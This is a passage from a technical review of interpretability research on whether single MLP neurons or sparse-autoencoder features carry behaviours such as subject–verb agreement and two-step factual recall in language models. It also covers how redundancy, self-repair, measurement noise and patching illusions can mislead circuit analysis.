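Here d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i is its strength (usually zero), b is a fixed offset, and ε is the error, the part the SAE fails to reproduce. Marks and colleagues trained one SAE for each attention output, each MLP output and the residual stream after each layer. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as its input vector had coordinates.

A node in their circuits is either one feature at one token position or the error at one position, so the same feature at two positions counts twice. They scored the nodes by integrated gradients with ten steps. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Ablating a few feature nodes wiped out the model's performance, while doing the same damage with neurons meant ablating hundreds.

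In the published version of the paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) added a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, where the gap was even wider. About 500 nodes explained most of the behaviour, while it took about 50,000 neurons to explain half of it. This is expected if each feature is spread thinly over many neurons.

However, the feature counts favour SAEs, because an error node counts as one unit even though it is a whole vector with as many coordinates as the activation itself. Marks and colleagues say that such nodes can't be fairly compared with neurons, and they also report results without them. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did limited harm, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model, even though the errors made up only 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in Pythia's activations. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* found the same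 disruption in Gemma-2-2B, but restoring a narrow group of features from the later middle layers completely reversed it. The errors may therefore hold early forms of features that the model builds up over several layers.

The headline figure is also an average over four kinds of sentence. For agreement across a relative clause, as in "The girl that the teacher sees", the Pythia circuit that Marks and colleagues examined closely had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. The corresponding Gemma circuit had 223 nodes and the same faithfulness.

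The evaluation also leaves out the first third of the layers, because units there tend to respond to particular words and the test sentences use different words from those used to find the circuit. This is reasonable for grammar, but it means the counts don't measure how many early units a behaviour needs.

### Coordinates that are not neurons

The 1,500 "neurons" are coordinates of attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, rather than MLP neurons in the sense used so far. In a footnote, Marks and colleagues define a neuron as any direction aligned with the model's axes, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. Their neuron circuits therefore use the same vectors that the SAEs decompose. None of these vectors has a privileged basis.

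A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a single MLP neuron did all the work. It would push the residual stream along its output vector v, and the effect on the logit difference would be proportional to

Σ g_k · v_k

where g_k is the slope of the logit difference with respect to coordinate k of the stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, this sum has 4,096 terms. If the entries of both vectors behaved like independent draws from a normal distribution, the effective number of coordinates would be about (2/π)² × 4,096, or 1,660. One neuron would do everything, but someone who tested the coordinates of the MLP output would see an effect spread over more than a thousand of them. Superposition would have nothing to do with it.

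Arora and colleagues tested this on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using the same four kinds of sentence and building on Marks and colleagues' code. For each kind, they chose the circuit using 300 pairs of prompts and evaluated it on 40 others. They first compared MLP neurons with coordinates of the MLP output, keeping integrated gradients as the score for both. The hundredfold reduction mentioned earlier comes from this comparison.

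This is partly because MLP neurons had a wider range of scores and more outliers than the other kinds of unit, so their highest scores added up to more. The top-scoring neurons were also spread more evenly over the model's layers, whereas the top-scoring coordinates of MLP outputs were heavily concentrated in the last two.

This result can't be used directly to correct the earlier counts, because Marks and colleagues' circuits mix units from attention, MLP layers and the residual stream, while each of Arora and colleagues' circuits uses one kind. When a circuit consists only of MLP neurons, ablating the neurons outside it leaves the attention layers running, so the circuit doesn't have to account for what they do. Dividing the 50,000 for Gemma by 100 would give 500, the same as the number of SAE nodes, but that coincidence doesn't mean much.

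### Ranking the neurons with RelP

With integrated gradients, MLP neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by changing the score to RelP, which they developed at the same time as Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (*RelP*, 2025). Like attribution patching, RelP multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by a slope.

The difference is that the slope comes from a simplified copy of the model, in which three nonlinear operations are frozen at the values they have on the original prompt:

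- **Normalisation.** Before each layer reads the residual stream, the model divides the stream by a measure of its overall size. RelP treats this divisor as a constant.
- **The Swish curve.** Swish multiplies its input z by σ(z), a number between 0 and 1 that depends on z. RelP keeps σ(z) fixed.
- **Attention weights.** These determine how much an attention head takes from each token. RelP holds them fixed and lets only the information that the head carries vary.

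The ordinary slope of Swish describes the effect of a tiny change in z, and for moderately negative inputs it can have the opposite sign to σ(z). Freezing Swish replaces this slope with σ(z), which equals Swish(z)/z, the average slope between 0 and z. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline would estimate that average by taking many steps. For this one operation, RelP computes it in a single step.

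The gated layer needs one more adjustment, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose a = 3 and b = 4, so the output a·b is 12. The slope with respect to a is 4, so a scores 3 × 4 = 12. The slope with respect to b is 3, so b also scores 12, and the total is 24, twice the output. Without a correction, each gated layer would double the scores that pass through it, and a path through five such layers would be counted 32 times. The half rule halves the slope at each multiplication, so the two scores become 6 each. Arora and colleagues prove that, with this rule and a zero baseline, the total score stays the same from layer to layer.

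With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four kinds of sentence. These circuits were about as small as those made of SAE features. RelP uses the simplified model only to rank the neurons. Arora and colleagues measured faithfulness by ablating everything outside the circuit in the real model, so errors in the approximation can't make a circuit look more faithful than it is.

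These 200 are again counted separately at each token position. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 MLP neurons, or 458,752 in total. "The secretaries near the cars" takes up six positions, including the beginning-of-text marker, so there are about 2.75 million possible nodes. A circuit of 200 nodes contains fewer than one in 13,000 of them.

RelP holds the attention weights fixed, so it misses any effect a neuron has by changing where a later head attends. This doesn't seem to matter much for agreement, since the circuits it finds are nearly complete, but it could matter for behaviours that depend on finding the right word in the text.

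### Was it the units or the score?

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' experiments help to separate the two changes. They ran RelP on Pythia-70M but kept Marks and colleagues' definition of a neuron. With that definition, the better score helped little. Although the neuron circuits became somewhat more faithful than with integrated gradients, reproducing half of the behaviour still took about 1,500 neurons.

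| Study | Model | Units | Score | Number of units | Behaviour reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M | SAE features and errors | Integrated gradients | under 100 | most |
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M | coordinates of outputs and stream | Integrated gradients | about 1,500 | half |
| Marks and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | SAE features and errors | Integrated gradients | about 500 | most |
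| Marks and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | coordinates of outputs and stream | Integrated gradients | about 50,000 | half |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | Pythia-70M | coordinates of outputs and stream | RelP | about 1,500 | half |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | MLP neurons | RelP | about 200 | nearly all |

The evidence that RelP is accurate is strongest for units larger than a single neuron. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared its scores with real patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model had to work out who received an object. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching. But they first summed the scores across each vector's coordinates, so this tests the score for a whole layer at one token. It doesn't show that RelP predicts the effect of patching a single neuron.

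RelP's advantage also varies with the task. Arora and colleagues tried RelP on a public benchmark for finding circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers. RelP did only as well as the simple attribution method on average over five tasks in Llama 3.1. It seems to help most where ordinary slopes are especially unreliable.

### Other prompts and other models

Matched pairs are hard to find for most behaviours, so Arora and colleagues repeated the search without the partner prompts, scoring each neuron by its distance from zero instead of its distance from its value on the partner prompt. Circuits made of MLP neurons were still much smaller than those made of the coordinates of other vectors, and circuits found with RelP again needed fewer neurons than those found with integrated gradients. Both results held whether they set the remaining neurons to their averages or to zero.

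For this test, the researchers still had to know which two answers to compare, because the score measured the preference for one verb form over the other. A neuron that only signals that a verb comes next should raise both forms and get little credit.

They also tested two Gemma 2 models on the paired prompts. In the 2-billion-parameter model, circuits built from MLP neurons were again about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs, at similar faithfulness and completeness. The 9-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. In both models, neurons came close to SAE features, and quadrupling the size of the SAE's dictionary in the smaller model made little difference.

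Neurons can compete with SAE features partly because some of those features are nearly the same as individual neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that, in an SAE trained on the output of one MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B, 4.39 per cent of features closely matched a single neuron. These features accounted for 19.2 per cent of all feature activations.

### How the effect is divided

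A circuit of 200 neurons could consist of a few strong neurons and many weak ones, or of 200 equal contributors. Arora and colleagues list the highest integrated-gradients scores in a 500-node circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". The top neuron, L30/N11158 (neuron 11158 in layer 30), scores 0.516 at the last word. The next scores 0.357 and the tenth about 0.2, after which the scores fall gradually to 0.033 at the end of the list. Some neurons stand out, but none accounts for nearly the whole effect.

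Most of the neurons listed at the subject, "secretaries", are in the middle layers and represent whether the noun is singular or plural. At the last word, "cars", where the model predicts the verb, most are in the last few layers and favour one verb form. Several neurons are listed at more than one position, so there are fewer distinct neurons than nodes. For example, L19/N12056 is listed at "secretaries", "near" and "cars".

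Many of the neurons in this small circuit have fairly clear roles. For example, L17/N4140 responds to plural nouns in several languages. Others look polysemantic, especially when both signs of their activation are considered. L30/N13476 is positive at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural verbs and nouns in other languages.

The connections between the neurons are much less compact. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed the weakest connections between them. They had to keep about 100,000 connections for faithfulness to stay above 80 per cent.

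### From Dallas to Austin

Agreement requires only one fact about the subject, but Arora and colleagues also studied a question that takes two steps of recall: "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. An earlier study at Anthropic had used cross-layer transcoders, a trained substitute for all the MLP layers, to find units for both steps in a Claude model. Arora and colleagues looked for similar steps in the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

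They had no partner prompt, so they scored each neuron by its contribution to the sum of the model's five highest logits. After excluding 12 neurons that were active on almost every input, they kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5 per cent of this sum, which left 257. This count depends on the threshold and isn't an estimate of how many neurons are needed to produce the answer.

From the 257, the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which another language model had written automatically. They sorted these by hand into six clusters:

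| Cluster | Neurons | Examples of what they respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | the word "capital" in English and other languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | the word "state"; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | contexts that call for a capital city |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" |

To test a cluster, they multiplied its activations by a number between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's top prediction. Every cluster except "state" could change the answer in a way that fitted its label. For instance, when they suppressed the two "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of a different state.

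So two neurons can make the model behave as if the question were about another state. But multiplying an activation by −4 is a much stronger intervention than ablating it, and the result doesn't show that these neurons normally carry most of the information about Texas. The clusters are also less specific than their names suggest. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, so the model probably identifies Dallas by a combination of neurons, including some outside the 23.

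One neuron in the "say a capital" cluster, L23/N8079, responds to "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues scaled its activation between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions about different cities. In most of them, scaling this one neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

This effect is large, but it is the same for many states, so the neuron seems more likely to signal which kind of answer to give than to store the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. In this respect it resembles the baseball neuron in Pythia.

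Importance was distributed differently in other tasks. For addition, Arora and colleagues looked for neurons that matter only when the answer ends in a particular digit, and found at least one for each of the ten digits. L28/N11237 contributed 3.67 per cent of the total score on sums ending in 2 and essentially nothing on other sums. For the other digits, the most selective neuron for each contributed between 0.8 and 2.4 per cent.

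When they asked the model for the opposite of a word in nine languages, they found no neuron that represented "opposite" in general, and no single neuron that controlled the language of the answer. Hundreds of neurons were strongly associated with a particular language. The same method applied to the same model finds one dominant neuron for capitals but none for opposites.

### What the smaller count overturns

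Arora and colleagues' results undermine the earlier neuron counts as evidence for superposition. A circuit of 1,500 or 50,000 coordinates is weak evidence of how widely features are spread over MLP neurons, because those coordinates aren't MLP neurons. Even a model with one neuron per feature could have produced large counts.

The neuron circuit was about the same size as the circuit made of SAE features, which is harder to reconcile with superposition. If each feature were spread over 400 neurons, as in the invented layer described earlier, the neuron circuit should be far larger. Either the features that matter for agreement line up fairly well with neurons, or SAE features are fragments of something larger. The second explanation is plausible because SAEs are known to split one feature into several.

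Almost every English sentence has a singular or plural subject, so one would expect a model to give grammatical number its own neurons rather than represent it in superposition. State capitals are less common, but they are still among the best-known facts in English text. A model could have a compact circuit for either and still use heavy superposition for the thousands of obscure facts it stores.

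The agreement circuit's task is also easier than the athlete lookup in Pythia's early layers. Its 200 neurons only have to pass on whether a noun is singular or plural, and averaging the other neurons' activations over similar sentences preserves much of what those sentences have in common. To name an athlete's sport, a model has to recognise one of 1,500 different combinations of names. If each athlete needed a different set of 200 neurons, each circuit would be small, but the whole lookup could still involve most of the neurons in a layer.

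The models also differ in their MLP layers, which are gated in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 but plain GELU layers in GPT-2 and Pythia. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may let a model represent more features without using more neurons for each. If they are right, individual neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia could really be less important than those in newer models.

Even in Llama, if 200 neurons contributed equally, each would account for only 0.5 per cent of the effect. The actual shares are unequal, but someone patching the neurons one at a time could still easily dismiss most of the circuit. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they have since built a system that groups and describes the neurons automatically.

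## What besides superposition can make single neurons look unimportant?

A neuron that matters can look unimportant when another neuron does the same job, when later layers offset its removal, or when the measurement is too coarse to detect its effect. Researchers have found all three in real language models. A useful first test is to compare the sum of the effects of removing neurons one at a time with the effect of removing them all together. The two should be about equal if many neurons each carry a small share of one feature and the shares add.

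### Redundant neurons

Suppose two neurons have activations a and b, both equal to 1, and a later layer computes min(1, a + b). The output is 1, and it stays at 1 if either activation is set to 0, but it falls to 0 if both are. Patching either neuron alone therefore has no effect, although together the neurons account for the whole output. If the layer instead computes an AND, max(0, a + b − 1), setting either activation to 0 makes the output 0, so the single effects add up to twice the joint effect.

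The pattern reverses if both neurons start at 0 and the researcher restores them:

| Later layer computes | Remove one | Remove both | Restore one | Restore both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b), an OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| max(0, a + b − 1), an AND | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (a + b)/2, a plain sum | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves the general result that corrupting units can't recover a complete OR gate and restoring them can't recover a complete AND gate. Most methods for finding circuits corrupt units, so they tend to miss redundant ones.

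Restoring a single neuron also helps distinguish redundancy from superposition. Restoring one of two redundant neurons brings back the whole output, while restoring one of 400 neurons that share a feature brings back 1/400 of it, or nothing if the later layer has a threshold.

Some MLP neurons are clearly redundant with one another. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examined a group of six neurons labelled "an + vowel". The researchers ablated nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers, then tested all 64 subsets of the group on 100 prompts. Removing any one member hardly changed the model's predictions, even if it was the neuron that did most on its own. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports a more extreme case in two small Llama 3.2 models. Masking any one, two or three of four critical neurons did mild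 damage, but masking all four raised perplexity by up to five or six orders of magnitude. Those four neurons keep the model working at all, so this result is only weak evidence about how it recalls a fact.

Facts may have redundant neurons too. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) looked for groups of knowledge neurons in which suppressing some of the neurons has little effect, but suppressing all of them makes the model much less likely to produce the fact. The search kept only groups that fit this pattern, so finding them doesn't show how common they are. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) also describes separate subsets of neurons that can each express the same fact.

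What is described as "redundancy" can also be hard to distinguish from superposition. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a layer designed to have easily interpreted units, yet ablating one of them changed the log probability of the next token by less than 0.001. The paper attributes this to redundancy, because training had spread each feature over many carriers. Ablating a block of units had a larger effect than their individual effects would predict, which supports that interpretation. But superposition could also spread a feature over many carriers, so telling the two apart would still require restoring the units one at a time.

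### Self-repair

Two redundant units can both be active all along, or one can take over only when the other is removed, which interpretability researchers call self-repair. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) notes that self-repair is easier to find, because a researcher can remove a unit already known to matter and see what becomes important in its place.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model while studying factual recall. They expected removing an attention layer to lower the answer's score by at least the layer's direct contribution, since later layers would also lose its information. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less. In their examples, a later attention layer raised the score more than before, and late MLP layers that had been lowering it did so less.

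Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit directly, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many models, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes removing a head improved the prediction.

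Part of the repair comes from normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so before computing the logits the model divides it by a smaller number, S′ instead of S, and everything left in the stream counts for more. The change in the logit is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. With a logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

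Neurons also help make up for the loss of a head. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, the last-layer MLP neuron that compensated most made up for 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. This neuron varied with the prompt.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, at least for judging whether a statement is true. In four models, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the verdict. They then varied the true/false signal in these neurons from its normal strength (λ = 1) through none (λ = 0) to fully reversed (λ = −1), and measured how much each later unit r contributed to the verdict:

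E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ

A unit with own_r = 1 and γ_r = −3 contributes −2 in the normal model and +1 once the signal is gone. It follows the same rule in both cases, even though it appears to compensate for the lost signal. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope γ_r clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the change here, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, which comes from attention heads on general text.

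If repair is proportional in this way, it can't turn a concentrated effect into a diffuse one. Suppose later layers cancel 70 per cent of any change. A whole-layer effect of 2.0 shrinks to 0.6, and 400 neuron effects of 0.005 shrink to 0.0015 each, so the effective number of neurons is still 400. A neuron with an effect of 1.0 would shrink to 0.3 and still stand out. Repair can hide an important neuron only if it cancels a larger share of that neuron's effect than of the whole layer's effect.

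Repair can make attention heads look unimportant. In GPT-2 small, three heads help to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three lowers the preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant unit in every measurement on the intact model.

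They therefore score each unit by how much the size of its effect grows after the main units are removed. This score ranked a known backup head above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score from the intact model. They tested only heads, but the same comparison could be made with neurons. Researchers can also remove a neuron while holding later layers at their original outputs. If the neuron's effect becomes large, later layers had been compensating for its removal. If the neuron carries only a small share of a feature, its effect should stay small. For a neuron at an earlier token, researchers have to leave some later attention layers free, because the neuron can affect the answer only through them.

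### Separate mechanisms that add up

A diffuse effect may also come from many units doing different things. In Pythia 2.8B, *Summing Up the Facts* found four mechanisms that help complete "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads extract facts about the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others promote countries in general, a third group does both, and the MLP layers at the end of the prompt also promote countries. The model answers "Italy" because all four mechanisms promote it.

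The paper illustrates this with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to the score if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The model answers yes if the score is positive, which requires both parts to add 1. Neither part detects divisibility by 6 on its own. For example, 12 scores 0.5 because both parts contribute, while 8 scores −0.5 because only the first does.

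If hundreds of neurons each supplied a different piece of evidence in this way, removing one would barely matter, even if each had a single clear meaning and there were no superposition. The evidence so far concerns attention heads and whole MLP layers. The researchers only suggest that individual neurons probably promote narrower groups of words than a whole layer does.

Changing the prompts helps distinguish superposition from a combination of separate mechanisms. Comparing summed with joint effects doesn't, because both accounts predict that effects add. One can replace "Colosseum" with "Louvre" while still asking for a country, or replace "country" with "city" while keeping the landmark. If different neurons respond to the two swaps, the original effect combined at least two mechanisms, though either could still use superposition internally. The choice of wrong answer also affects which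 mechanisms are measured. If a neuron promotes all countries equally, it affects the logit difference between "Italy" and "Rome" but not the one between "Italy" and "Spain".

### Measures that barely move

Suppose a model prefers "Paris" by 1.5 logits, and 400 neurons in one layer each add 0.005 logits to that preference, for a total of 2.0. A researcher would have to remove more than 300 of them to change the answer, so removing any one neuron has no effect on accuracy.

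Even a patch with a large effect on the logit difference can rarely change the answer. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) made a patch in GPT-2 small that removed 46.7 per cent of the logit difference on average but changed the answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases. They point out that three components with such an effect would together change the answer reliably.

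Neurons can also look redundant when their effects simply add up and the test checks only whether the total passes a threshold. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three small models two-step questions, such as one leading from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons, replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, and tested all 4,096 subsets. Patching all 12 made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to produce that preference.

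The neurons' effects were close to additive, with a subset's effect typically about 80 per cent of the sum of its neurons' separate effects. Two separate subsets can therefore each be sufficient without being copies of one mechanism. If 12 neurons together shift the preference by more than twice what is needed, they can be split into two halves that each shift it far enough. Yavuz's results fit this explanation, since separate sufficient subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the model had only a modest preference for the right answer, but in 4 of 13 where the preference was strong. Yavuz chose the dividing line between modest and strong after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs confirmation.

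Smooth measures can also mislead. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. Because the reasoning already contains the answer, the loss on the answer was only 0.00009 to 0.0036, and removing a component could barely affect it. In two of the four models, one attention head received at least 96 per cent of the total importance. A measure that can barely change can therefore make importance look concentrated as well as absent.

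Mishra instead measured each neuron by its effect on the loss on the reasoning, but numerical precision limited the measurements. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the median effect of one neuron was 0.000024, while a disturbance no larger than a rounding error changed the loss by about 0.0001. Rankings from two halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.06 for single neurons, compared with 0.78 for groups of 100.

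The single-neuron effects also failed to predict the effect of removing neurons together. In all 50 groups of 100, the sum of the single effects implied that removing the group would improve the model's predictions, but in 90 per cent of groups, removing it made the predictions worse. Mishra concludes that individual effects cancel. They may, but a sum of 100 measurements below the noise floor is weak evidence, and a small rounding error that always goes in the same direction could produce the same pattern. Running the model at higher precision would help decide between these explanations. Measuring the logit difference at one chosen token would also help, because averaging over a long chain of reasoning dilutes an effect that occurs at only a few tokens.

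### Gradient scores that miss neurons

Attribution scores rely on gradients, which introduces errors. If an error makes the few strongest neurons score too low, importance looks thinly spread over the rest.

Kramár and colleagues developed AtP* to correct two such errors. One occurs when an attention head already gives one token nearly all its weight, so a tiny change has no effect but a full patch would. AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the slope only for the rest of the model. This correction applies to the vectors that determine where a head attends, not to MLP neurons.

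For neurons, AtP* corrects errors that arise when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises a logit by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, so its real effect is 0.1. If the slope overstates the indirect effect by 11 per cent, the score is about zero. AtP* recomputes the score once per layer, blocking the slope through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives a score of 1.0, while the other scores stay near zero. In a model with 32 layers, the average is then about 0.03, which may be enough for the neuron to be selected for real patching.

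When Pythia 12B had to name Barcelona's country, this recovered some of the most important neurons that the plain score had missed. It helped less over many prompts, because the cancellation depends on the prompt. Kramár and colleagues recommend the plain score for neurons on a whole dataset. Cancellation is therefore more likely to explain why a neuron is missed on one prompt than why importance is spread thinly over many neurons on a dataset.

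They also offer a way to check for effects that the scores miss. After setting aside the top-ranked neurons, they patch random subsets of the rest. For each neuron, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. This gives an upper limit on how large a missed effect could be, but it assumes that effects roughly add, so the check could still miss an important neuron that has an equally capable backup.

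### When an effect looks too concentrated

Ranking thousands of neurons can also make unimportant ones look important. If 10,000 neurons had no effect and their scores were random noise from a normal distribution, the top 100 would still average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. On fresh prompts, their average would fall back to zero. A researcher who selected and tested neurons on the same prompts would mistake this noise for a strong group effect.

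Comparing the group with randomly chosen neurons isn't enough either. In another experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that answers questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effect held for rephrased and new questions. But when Yavuz replaced these neurons' activations with values from other capital questions, the preference hardly changed. The activations had a typical size of 2.53 and varied by only about 0.12 between questions, so the neurons supplied a nearly constant signal and showed no sign of carrying information about a particular capital.

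A fair control group must match the selected group in any property that could produce the effect without the claimed mechanism. For neurons, this means similar layers, activation sizes and changes between the two prompts. To test whether their three heads had specific backups, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the original set in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Removing these sets didn't reveal the known backups on new prompts, and the resulting ranking was slightly worse than chance.

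### Patching a pathway that is normally inactive

If a feature is spread over 400 neurons, the natural way to confirm it is to patch the direction they share. But a strong effect from one direction doesn't prove that the model uses it. Makelov and colleagues show why with a network that copies a number x from input to output. It has three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), and y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could change the output but is always 0. Only the third passes x to the output.

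We can now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction that points equally along the first two units. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for the original input and (5, 0, 5) for the other. The first unit differs by 4, and the patch splits this difference equally between the first two units, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had copied the real signal, even though the third unit hasn't changed. The patch used the difference in the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, to switch on the second unit, which was inactive.

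This can happen in many dimensions of an MLP layer. In GPT-2 small, at least 2,304 of the hidden activation's 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the layer's output. The patch that removed 46.7 per cent of the logit difference was an example. Makelov and colleagues had trained a direction in one MLP layer to control which of two names the model gives, yet patching that layer's whole hidden activation slightly strengthened the right answer. When they removed the part of the direction that the down-projection maps to zero, the effect fell from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent. If the patch had worked through information the layer uses, removing that part should have made little difference.

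They also show that patching a direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the down-projection matrix. An edit can therefore make a model output a new fact even if the edited layer didn't store the old one.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that the definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. It attributes the real examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions. The toy network gives some support to the first objection, since Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating its hidden units can make the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. Whether or not these objections hold, if patching one direction has a large effect and patching the whole layer has none, the direction's effect alone is poor evidence that the layer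 normally contributes.

### A test protocol

A sound test of whether a neuron effect is diffuse could go as follows:

1. Choose a logit difference that isolates the fact in question, and swap in activations from matched prompts. Run the model at high precision, and measure how much the result varies after a disturbance the size of a rounding error.
2. Rank the neurons on one set of prompts and do everything else on another, with new subjects and new wordings. Patch the top neurons for real, along with random samples of the neurons that scored low.
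3. Remove the top neuron, then the top 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the whole layer. Restore the same sets in the corrupted run.
4. At each size, repeat this with many random sets matched for layer, activation size and change between prompts.
5. Add up the single-neuron effects in each set and divide by the joint effect.

Experiments need to patch progressively larger sets of neurons because there are soon too many subsets to test them all. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, but 40 have more than a trillion. When single-neuron effects are near the noise floor, small measurement errors can also add up. If each of 100 measurements is off by 0.001 in the same direction, their sum is off by 0.1.

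When removing neurons gives a ratio far below 1, redundancy, self-repair or a threshold is probably hiding the effects of single neurons. Restoring neurons one at a time can reveal redundancy, and holding later layers fixed can reveal self-repair. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the neurons work like an AND. If the ratio is close to 1 and the joint effect grows slowly over hundreds of neurons, the effect really is diffuse, but the cause could still be either superposition or many separate mechanisms. Telling these two apart requires checking what the same neurons do on other prompts.

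## When do a few neurons carry the effect, and are they the same from prompt to prompt?

A few neurons can carry most of a layer's effect when every prompt requires the same small computation. The clearest case is addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where 28 neurons account for most of one layer's effect across thousands of different sums. On most tasks researchers have checked, though, the important neurons are largely different from one prompt to the next. Averaging over many prompts can therefore give a much longer list of important neurons than any single prompt would.

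### Later years in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small favours numbers above 32 after the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) traced this preference in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* by path patching with a second prompt whose start year ends in 01. A few attention heads bring the start year to the end of the prompt, and the last four MLP layers turn it into a preference for later years.

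They then patched each of the 3,072 neurons in the second-to-last layer, letting the change reach only the logits. Most neurons had almost no effect. The top ten together roughly produced the right pattern, raising the logits of later years and lowering those of earlier ones, and the top 100 or 200 came close to the whole layer's pattern. These comparisons were made by eye from heatmaps, so they show the shape of the neurons' joint output but not what share of the effect the neurons carry.

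As Hanna and colleagues point out, no single neuron could produce the right cutoff for every prompt. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so its activation can only scale one pattern of preferences over end years. The right pattern has its cutoff at 32 for one prompt and at 64 for another, and scaling doesn't move a cutoff. If one layer had to produce an exact cutoff for each of the 97 start years they tested, it would need at least 97 neurons, because none of the 97 patterns is a weighted sum of the others, though a blurred cutoff needs far fewer. Some of the spread across neurons in this task would therefore exist even in a model without superposition.

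### Addition with 28 neurons

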